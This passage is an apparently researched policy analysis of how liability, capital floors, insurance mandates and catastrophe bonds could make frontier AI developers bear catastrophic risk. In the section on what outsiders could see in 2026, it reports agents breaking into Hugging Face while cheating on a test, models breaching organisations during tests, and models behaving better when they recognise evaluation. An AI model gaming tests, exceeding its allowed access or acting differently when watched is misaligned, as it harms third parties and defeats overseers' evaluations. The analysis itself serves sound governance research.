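No developer could pay for harm in the trillions. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he thinks someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Insurance wouldn't cover the rest. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

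### Floors of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion

The table gives a rough guess at which AI developers would meet a minimum asset requirement at three possible levels, if regulators counted all of a developer's net assets.

| Developer | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) | Yes | Probably | Uncertain |
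| Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere | A few | No | No |
| Academic groups and volunteers | No | No | No |

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, don't have a separate row in the table because they range from Meta to groups of students. A minimum asset requirement would leave open-weight releases to the richest firms and to foreign developers whose models people could still download.

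Fewer developers would qualify if regulators also made them keep the money in safe assets, which Easterbrook and Fischel thought an effective requirement must do. At a 5% cost of capital, setting aside $10 billion costs $500 million a year, five times Cohere's revenue in mid-2025. A $100 billion minimum would cost $5 billion a year and tie up almost half the combined total of what Anthropic had in June and what it raised in November.

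Under Shavell's condition, excluding a group is worthwhile if its average gain is less than the social cost of its taking part. Suppose a start-up like Cohere produces a gain of $100 million a year. Excluding it would be worthwhile if it had, for example, more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. That probability seems high for a company well behind the frontier, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

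Academic groups' gain from their research isn't money, so they can't borrow against it to meet the requirement, and much of it goes to other people. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that safety research is a public good, because anyone can use a published idea and it is hard to charge them for it. Shavell's model counts only the injurer's gain, so it would understate what society loses by excluding a university safety group. The model can also overstate the loss from excluding a developer. In another of Weil's examples, a developer publishes details of an AI model that help lagging companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care.

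Some of the lost benefit would come back, as it did in Texas, where other companies took over many of the leases that small producers gave up. Most of Cohere's customers could buy a similar service from Google or Anthropic. But the remaining developers wouldn't necessarily do the research that an academic group had planned, particularly research on flaws in their own models.

The two lower floors would probably remove little risk. Shavell assumes that every injurer could cause the same harm, so those with the fewest assets are the least careful. In AI, the developers with the most money generally train the most powerful models, so assets and potential harm tend to rise together. A $1 billion floor would exclude a start-up with $100 million whose model could do at most $50 million of harm, even though the start-up could pay for all of it. The same floor would admit a laboratory with $200 billion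 whose model could contribute to a $16 trillion pandemic, although the laboratory could pay for just over 1% of that harm.

The exception is a small group that starts from someone else's powerful model. It might remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for very little money and cause far more harm than it could pay for. A minimum asset requirement would apply to that group if regulators could find it, but would not stop a group that ignored the law. In some cases the original developer could also be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that victims might be able to sue everyone in the chain and collect the full amount from whichever defendant has the money.

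Only the $100 billion floor might exclude a company at the frontier. If it excluded OpenAI, it would remove a source of risk, but also a service that earned $10 billion in one quarter. The remaining developers would include Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

#### The objection about incumbents

Microsoft, Amazon and Google already have a strong position. Anthropic relies on them for computing capacity while competing with their models, and it has warned that they could favour their own products, according to NDTV Profit. A high minimum asset requirement would strengthen them further by removing rivals that rent their computers. That gives them a reason to argue for one, in addition to the motive that any established firm has.

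Excluding Mistral and a few universities wouldn't give the companies Trout describes as racing hardest, such as OpenAI and xAI, much reason to slow down. Those companies could meet most minimum asset requirements or raise the money to do so, so they would still be competing with each other.

Supporters of a floor can reply that it should apply only to models above some threshold of capability or risk. An academic group working on small models would then need no capital. This answers most of the objection, but the threshold has to keep up with the technology. Friedman warns that a rule based on a fixed model size might soon miss dangerous systems, because new designs could give smaller models the same capabilities. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone has to test the model, and the developer may not know the result until after it has paid for training.

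The reply also removes much of the reason for a floor. If training a model above the threshold costs billions, nearly everyone who can do it already meets a floor of $1 billion or even $10 billion, and a requirement that excludes nobody changes nothing in Shavell's model. A floor may still be worth having to prevent evasion, since it would stop a rich parent company from putting its most dangerous model into a subsidiary with no assets. It would also exclude the occasional new company that raised enough to train a powerful model but had spent it all by release.

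### Preventing harm and limiting it

Some of the precautions AI developers take mostly lower the probability of harm, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or waiting six months for better tools to examine it. Others mostly limit the damage, such as monitoring how people use a model, releasing it in stages and being able to switch it off quickly. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off every copy, so it has to rely much more on what it does before release.

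The level of an asset floor matters because a firm with too few assets may take no care at all when care would reduce the harm from an accident but not its likelihood. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident, and spending $1 billion on containment would limit the harm to $50 billion instead of $1 trillion. A developer with $200 billion at stake buys the containment, because it expects to lose $2 billion without it and $1.5 billion with it, including the spending on containment. A developer with $100 billion at stake expects to lose only $1 billion without containment, so it doesn't buy any, even though it could have paid for the $50 billion of harm. This developer would meet a floor of $100 billion but not one of $150 billion.

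### Harm that no capital or cover can meet

Neither an asset requirement nor private insurance can make developers bear the cost of a $16 trillion disaster. Three proposals are meant to do so by other means, and they differ in when the developer has to pay.

#### Friedman's shared residual liability

Under Friedman's plan, if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Each developer's share depends on how risky it is, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. He takes the idea from American guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims owed by a member that fails.

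Making rivals pay part of a careless firm's bill could create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own means. That firm would still lose everything it has in a catastrophe, so its incentive to take care would not change. Any improvement would therefore have to come from the other firms, which Friedman expects to watch one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

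The main doubt about the plan is whether developers would monitor each other. Competitors guard the details of their models closely, and a developer that paid for monitoring would share the savings with the others. Suppose five developers must share equally any loss that a sixth causes, and one of the five could spend 10 on monitoring to reduce their total expected payments by 20. It would save only 4 itself, so it wouldn't pay for the monitoring unless the others contributed. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law to make joint monitoring easier. The exemption would also let established developers set conditions for newcomers, and they would have good reason to be strict with any newcomer that had little money, because they would be paying for its accidents. His plan could therefore exclude the same start-ups as an asset floor would.

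Friedman's plan also has a limited range. If six developers could each pay 200, it would help with harms between 200 and 1,200. Together they could pay only 7.5% of the harm from a disaster that caused 16,000 in harm, and less if the disaster reduced the value of every AI company at once. Friedman doesn't claim that his plan would deal with catastrophic risk on its own.

#### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

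Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes that haven't happened. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If a release creates a probability r of an uninsurable harm H, and the expected number of related lawsuits over smaller accidents is q, the punitive damages in each should be

rH/q

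so that the developer expects to pay rH in total. The developer doesn't need instructions from a regulator, and Weil considers this the main advantage of liability, since he doubts that governments know how to make AI safe.

His main objection is that some risks may give no warning. If a model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, there will be no near miss to punish, and afterwards it will be too late to collect damages. He also told AXRP that American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages.

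The developer's assets limit this proposal too. In the interview, Weil imagines a release that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only people now alive. If q is 1, the punitive damages are $81 billion, which Anthropic might be able to pay. If q is 0.1, they are $810 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof. A developer with $200 billion to lose would face the right incentive only if q were at least 0.4.

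Weil isn't worried about juries that get the amount wrong, as long as they are right on average, but the errors cancel out only for developers that can pay the high awards. If a jury is equally likely to award $100 billion or $300 billion, a developer that can pay at most $200 billion expects to pay $150 billion, although the average award is $200 billion.

Weil's proposal might also lead developers to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of larger ones. He would therefore set higher punitive damages where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

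#### Trout's government indemnity

Trout has proposed that the government act openly as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Developers would pay before any accident, so the fee could work even for a disaster that gives no warning or leaves nobody to sue. For human extinction, the fee is in effect a tax on risk, because no one would be left to compensate.

Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey scored by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It is meant to give people an incentive to answer honestly.

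The fees would help to fund safety research, and developers would influence where the money went by contributing to projects themselves. Under the matching rule Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no match. If four developers each give $1 million instead, the project receives $16 million in total, of which $12 million is public money. The rule favours research that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

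The main difficulty is estimating the risk, because even honest experts can be wrong, and they disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. A fee based on the higher estimates would be at least five times as large as one based on the median. For a harm of $16 trillion, a developer with an annual risk of 0.1% would owe $16 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay from its revenue. At 1% it would owe $160 billion, and no start-up and perhaps no AI company could stay in business. That fee would be right if the risk estimate was right, but if the estimate was ten times too high, the fee would do more to exclude developers than any of the three floors.

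The fee also makes developers more careful only if it falls when they become safer. Experts who rely on general knowledge of the industry will set much the same fee for a careful developer as for a careless one with a similar model. To tell the two apart, they would need to see the developers' tests, safeguards and security, which outsiders often can't.

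## Compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers

An insurer would have as much trouble telling a careful AI developer from a careless one as the experts who set Trout's fee would. In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement is certain to do at least as well as the best asset floor only if premiums fall when injurers take more care. For AI developers, the comparison therefore depends on how much of their care an insurer could see, whether that care is closely related to the risk of a disaster, and whether the insurer would charge less for it.

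### What an insurer would have to see

An insurer can easily check some of a developer's precautions, as Shavell's insurer can check for a safety device. It can find out whether the developer restricts access to its most powerful models or tested them before release. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests that insurers could set premiums by the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. But computing power and deployment mostly measure how much harm a model could do, so pricing by them discourages developers from training large models and deploying them widely without encouraging them to take more care.

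*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The paper is by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are covertly working against their developers. The relevant procedures include whether a company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how the company responds when it finds something worrying. An insurer can read the written procedures, but it would have to spend time inside the company to learn whether people follow them. Test results can also mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

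Shavell's model also assumes that the injurer knows p(x), the probability of harm at each level of care. An AI developer knows what it spends on safety but not how much that spending lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and its insurer doesn't know either. Even without moral hazard, then, the insurer could lower the premium only for precautions that people currently believe reduce the risk.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

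Two sets of incidents in 2026 suggest that even the developers didn't always see what their models were doing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

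Apollo Research notes that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the stage at which finished models are tested, so an insurer that relied on those tests would have missed it. Tom's Guide reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since documented the attack with Redwood Research and is investigating Anthropic's incidents (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

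In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

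This kind of access could solve part of an insurer's problem. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore meant to see the details and share evidence and conclusions. An insurer could base a premium on those conclusions without seeing the confidential details.

For now, though, developers largely decide what evaluators can see. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. METR's team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, because he expects them to spend most of their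 time keeping up with paperwork.

Employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, even if the fear is mistaken. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

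No jurisdiction appears to require frontier AI developers to hold a minimum amount of capital or liability cover. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, under which registered outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, none of the competing proposals in Congress is likely to advance soon.

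### Whether small failures predict large ones

Even with perfect access, an insurer would have almost no record of catastrophic losses. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of ten years without one would be about 61%. If the developers took less care and each one's annual risk rose to 2%, that chance would still be about 36%. An insurer could therefore learn little about the industry's risk from a decade without a catastrophe, and even less about any one developer's.

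Insurers would have to rely on smaller failures, as they did on violations in the Texas oil industry. Weil thinks this would work, because the precautions that prevent insurable losses are largely the ones that reduce catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, and he expects the worst accidents to involve the same failures. This seems plausible when a model escapes its developer's control, but less so when a model that is working normally helps a user with a biological weapon.

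The incidents are also a poor guide to which developer is safer. An insurer that ranked developers by the incidents they disclosed in 2026 would have rated OpenAI and Anthropic among the least safe, but some of their rivals may have looked less hard or disclosed less. If premiums rose with each reported incident, developers would have a reason not to look for incidents. Michigan's station owners had a similar reason to hide leaks, but they faced heavy federal penalties for doing so. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's 2025 law caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

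### Insurers as private regulators

Lawyers debated whether insurers make good regulators long before they applied the question to AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that they do in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer, like a regulator, has to work out which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor how people behave. According to Trout, supporters point to insurers that enforce safety codes, audit their customers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

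Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) makes the case against regulation by insurance. Sceptics point to insurers that charge too little to win business, or help customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Competition makes this worse because, when an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can take the benefit by offering that customer a lower premium. Neither side denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and Trout reports that even the sceptics think specialised insurers can be good at it.

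Schwarcz has since extended the argument to AI with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses cyber insurance as a precedent. In 2012 the American government held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers encouraged sprinklers.

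The market grew, but the discounts mostly didn't appear. Insurers sent out long questionnaires that couldn't show how well a company had set up its defences, and most then set premiums by revenue and industry. They avoided closer inspection partly because customers disliked it and could switch to another insurer. They also lacked data, since companies kept most attacks quiet. Insurers did not expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Even after an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record.

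Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts don't agree on how to make an AI model safe, whereas inspecting a company's computer network is at least familiar work. The two accept that insurers could price some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more favourable view. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password. Both views can be right, because an insurer can insist on a cheap, standard precaution that it can name in a contract and still be unable to judge how well a company uses it. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a firm that has multi-factor authentication but forgets to switch it on for some old accounts.

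Trout also defends cyber insurers' pricing. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused insured losses of $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims that year. This shows only that insurers charged enough in total. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, but they object that it gives customers no reason to become safer.

They would rather have governments require developers to report incidents and carry out tests and audits. These requirements could also support insurance, since they say that twenty years of compulsory reporting would have produced a stronger cyber insurance industry. Part of their argument is therefore about whether the requirements or insurance should come first.

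### Trout's two mandates

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He first asks whether something other than insurance, such as a race between competitors, is already making injurers careless. If nothing is, an insurer has nothing to correct, so its policy can only add moral hazard. He then asks whether the insurer would do enough to outweigh that moral hazard. The answer depends on the customers, the type of risk, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete.

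He thinks compulsory insurance for AI developers would help most with rare, large accidents that harm strangers. Customers already punish a firm whose product often harms them, and firms learn quickly from frequent accidents, so he expects a mandate covering those harms to achieve little.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
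| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Required cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named risks |
| Eligible insurers | Any, including the developer's own captive | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers by charging whatever wins business, and to learn about the risk from losses as they occur. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Much the same happened in cyber insurance.

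Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose so much on each of its few customers that it would be reckless not to study the risk in advance. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who became 30% safer when they let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, which suggests that motor insurers can observe some care if the customer agrees.

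The immediate problem is that insurers might not offer the cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to sell policies with limits of several hundred million dollars, at annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he thinks the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. So far, insurers have been seeking to exclude AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

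Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk in a joint underwriting association. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, adds that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

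Trout and Dattani both have a commercial interest in the subject. Dattani co-founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He was also on METR's board when he, Trout and Kvist, another of the company's founders, argued for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A tie like that would matter if insurers came to rely on METR's assessments.

A mutual would observe developers better, but it would have less incentive to price strictly. If five developers owned it equally and one caused a loss of $2 billion, the other four would bear $1.6 billion of it, which gives them a reason to inspect the fifth. But each needs the other four to approve its own practices, so all five might prefer to go easy on one another. Trout would require a high financial rating partly to resist this pressure.

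A more basic limit, which follows from Shavell's model, is that the premium under Trout's mandate can't do much to make the richest developers more careful. Suppose a developer has $200 billion and might cause harm of $1 trillion. Even if its insurer observed and priced its risk perfectly, $2 billion of cover would raise the amount that influences its care by only 1%, from $200 billion to $202 billion. A premium of 10% of the limit would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Any large effect would have to come from what the insurer learned and the conditions it set.

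#### His replies to critics

Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price each company's risk, though he notes that a government agency would too. Insurers could still refuse cover to developers that lack certain safeguards, such as protection against text that tricks a model into obeying an attacker. A premium based only on the size of a developer's operations would also discourage it from deploying too fast or too widely. This matches Shavell's result for cases where insurers cannot observe how much care is taken, but the effect would be weak for the leading developers if the premium is such a small part of their revenue.

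Another objection is that insurers would lobby to limit AI developers' liability, since lobbying often costs less than preventing accidents. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push the other way, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American tort reforms found little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. These are reasons to expect opposition to the insurers, but they don't show which side would win in a new industry where the developers side with the insurers.

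The worry he takes most seriously is that private regulation would displace public regulation, and he says it needs a paper of its own. The two sometimes support each other. Insurers have developed safety measures and then pressed governments to require them, as they did with airbags, and the threat of government action can keep private regulators strict. Much depends on whether the mandate includes reporting duties. If only the insurer collected the industry's safety data, the government would depend on it more every year.

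### What the developer would be liable for

Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so requiring it does not make a company pay for harm it isn't liable for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) on a draft Californian report makes this point in arguing that insurance alone would not make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. US law on liability for frontier AI remains unsettled, although Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now favours liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

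Trout wants strict liability for catastrophes. Under negligence, courts usually judge a firm by the normal practice of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry could therefore limit claims by keeping that standard low, and would have little reason to fund research that raised it. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer has to pay regardless of the standard.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can cost the people it protects more than it saves them. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside a model. But many victims already have health or other insurance. If the developer's policy covers the same injuries, people pay for overlapping cover through both their own premiums and the price of AI products. If strict liability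 prevented $30 of expected injury per person but added $50 to the cost of insurance, people would be worse off even with fewer accidents.

This objection is strong against a broad mandate for everyday injuries but seems weaker against a narrow one. Existing policies exclude many catastrophes, so there would be less duplication, and strangers who never buy an AI product wouldn't pay for the developer's cover through the product's price. Geistfeld's comparison also counts any improvement in safety, and avoiding even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a lot of duplicated cover.

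### Dividing the loss into layers

Insurers usually divide a large risk into layers. The customer bears the first part of any loss, an insurer pays the next part up to a limit, and other insurers or investors may cover the part above that.

Weil would make developers insure only what he calls the insurable layer. He compares this with proposals that would let developers hire licensed private auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who would have to pay if electrical equipment burned buildings down. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil thinks an amendment could connect the bill to insurance.

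He concedes that an insurer's judgement is reliable only up to the limit of its cover. An insurer that has sold $2 billion of cover pays the same whether the accident costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it too is judgment-proof beyond that limit and has no reason to charge for the extra harm. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have public officials oversee the risks that the premium leaves out.

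Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose adding a layer of catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company holds investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest, and if a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage. The advantage over an ordinary policy is that the money is set aside from the start, so payment does not depend on the insurer staying solvent.

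They guess that a disaster would cost investors 2% of their money in an average year, and that investors would want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so unfamiliar. Developers would then pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million, which might grow to several billion. Even the larger figure is small compared with what the leading developers already own.

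The interest on the bonds would fall as the developer did better on an independent safety index. The bonds would therefore reward care only as well as the index measured it, and whoever compiled the index would need as much access to the developer as an insurer would. The bond terms would also have to define the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years, while an automatic trigger might not cover the accident that happens. If payment depended on losses across the industry, a careful developer would share the cost of a careless one's mistakes.

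### A mandate, a capital floor and an uninsured first layer

Suppose the developer bears the first d dollars of a loss and the insurer pays the remaining c. Let θ be the share of any fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on as a lower premium. It is 1 if the insurer sees and prices all care, and 0 if it sees none. Let b measure how seriously the developer takes its own risk, so that b is a quarter if it thinks an accident only a quarter as likely as it is. As long as it can pay its share, the developer chooses its care by

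1 = −p′(x)(bd + θc)

Suppose that when a developer decides how careful to be, it gives a weight of b to each dollar of loss it would bear itself, θ to each insured dollar, and zero to each dollar that nobody would pay. This extends Shavell's model and is not a result in his papers. Insuring a loss that the developer could have paid makes it more careful only if θ is greater than b. For a loss it could not have paid, any θ above zero helps, although the premium leaves the developer with less to lose.

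The table uses the running example with every amount multiplied by ten, so an accident causes $10 billion of harm. The start-up has $2.5 billion, and both leading developers can pay in full. One leading developer judges its risk correctly, and the other thinks an accident is a quarter as likely as it really is. In the last row, each developer bears the first $5 billion of harm, or everything it has left if that is less, and must insure the rest. The figures give the social cost of each developer's activity in millions of dollars, first if insurers observe its care and then if they don't.

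| Rule | Realistic leader | Overconfident leader | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 / 190 | 240 / 240 | 240 / 240 |
| Capital floor of $10 billion | 190 / 190 | 240 / 240 | Excluded |
| Cover from the first dollar | 190 / 1,000 | 190 / 1,000 | 190 / 1,000 |
| Uninsured first layer | 190 / 202 | 196 / 308 | 190 / 245 |

The capital floor excludes the start-up and doesn't change what the leaders do, whether or not anyone can observe the developers' precautions. That makes it the safest rule for a regulator who knows nothing about those precautions, but it leaves the overconfident leader as careless as before.

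Insurance that covers losses from the first dollar is the best rule if insurers can observe how much care a developer takes, because the premium corrects for both the leader's overconfidence and the start-up's lack of money. If insurers can't observe care, it is by far the worst rule, because no developer takes any care and the chance of an accident rises to 10%. The premium would then be $1 billion, which would probably keep the start-up out of the market but not a leader with annual revenue in the tens of billions.

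Leaving the first layer of losses uninsured gives up little when insurers can observe developers' care well, and it prevents most of the harm from insurance when they can't. If premiums reflect a quarter of the benefit of care, which is between these extremes, the cost to society for the realistic leader is 240 with cover from the first dollar and 196 with cover only above $5 billion. Weil also wants developers to share costs so that they stay exposed to losses. Trout's required limit of $2 billion would fit this aim less well if it began at the first dollar, because it would insure the leaders against losses they can easily pay.

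The first layer works less well for a developer that underestimates its own risk. If insurers can't observe how much care a developer takes, the social cost for an overconfident leader is 308 with the first layer and 240 with no insurance. If founders are overconfident, as Trout argues, insurance is more valuable when the insurer can observe their care and more harmful when it can't.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that θ is still low for most of what matters, though it could rise if evaluators keep their access and publish their findings. A regulator could start with a large first layer and shrink it as premiums begin to reflect how much care developers take. The first layer would also need a capital rule to keep the money available to victims, and a ban on developers covering it with a policy from an insurer they own (a captive).
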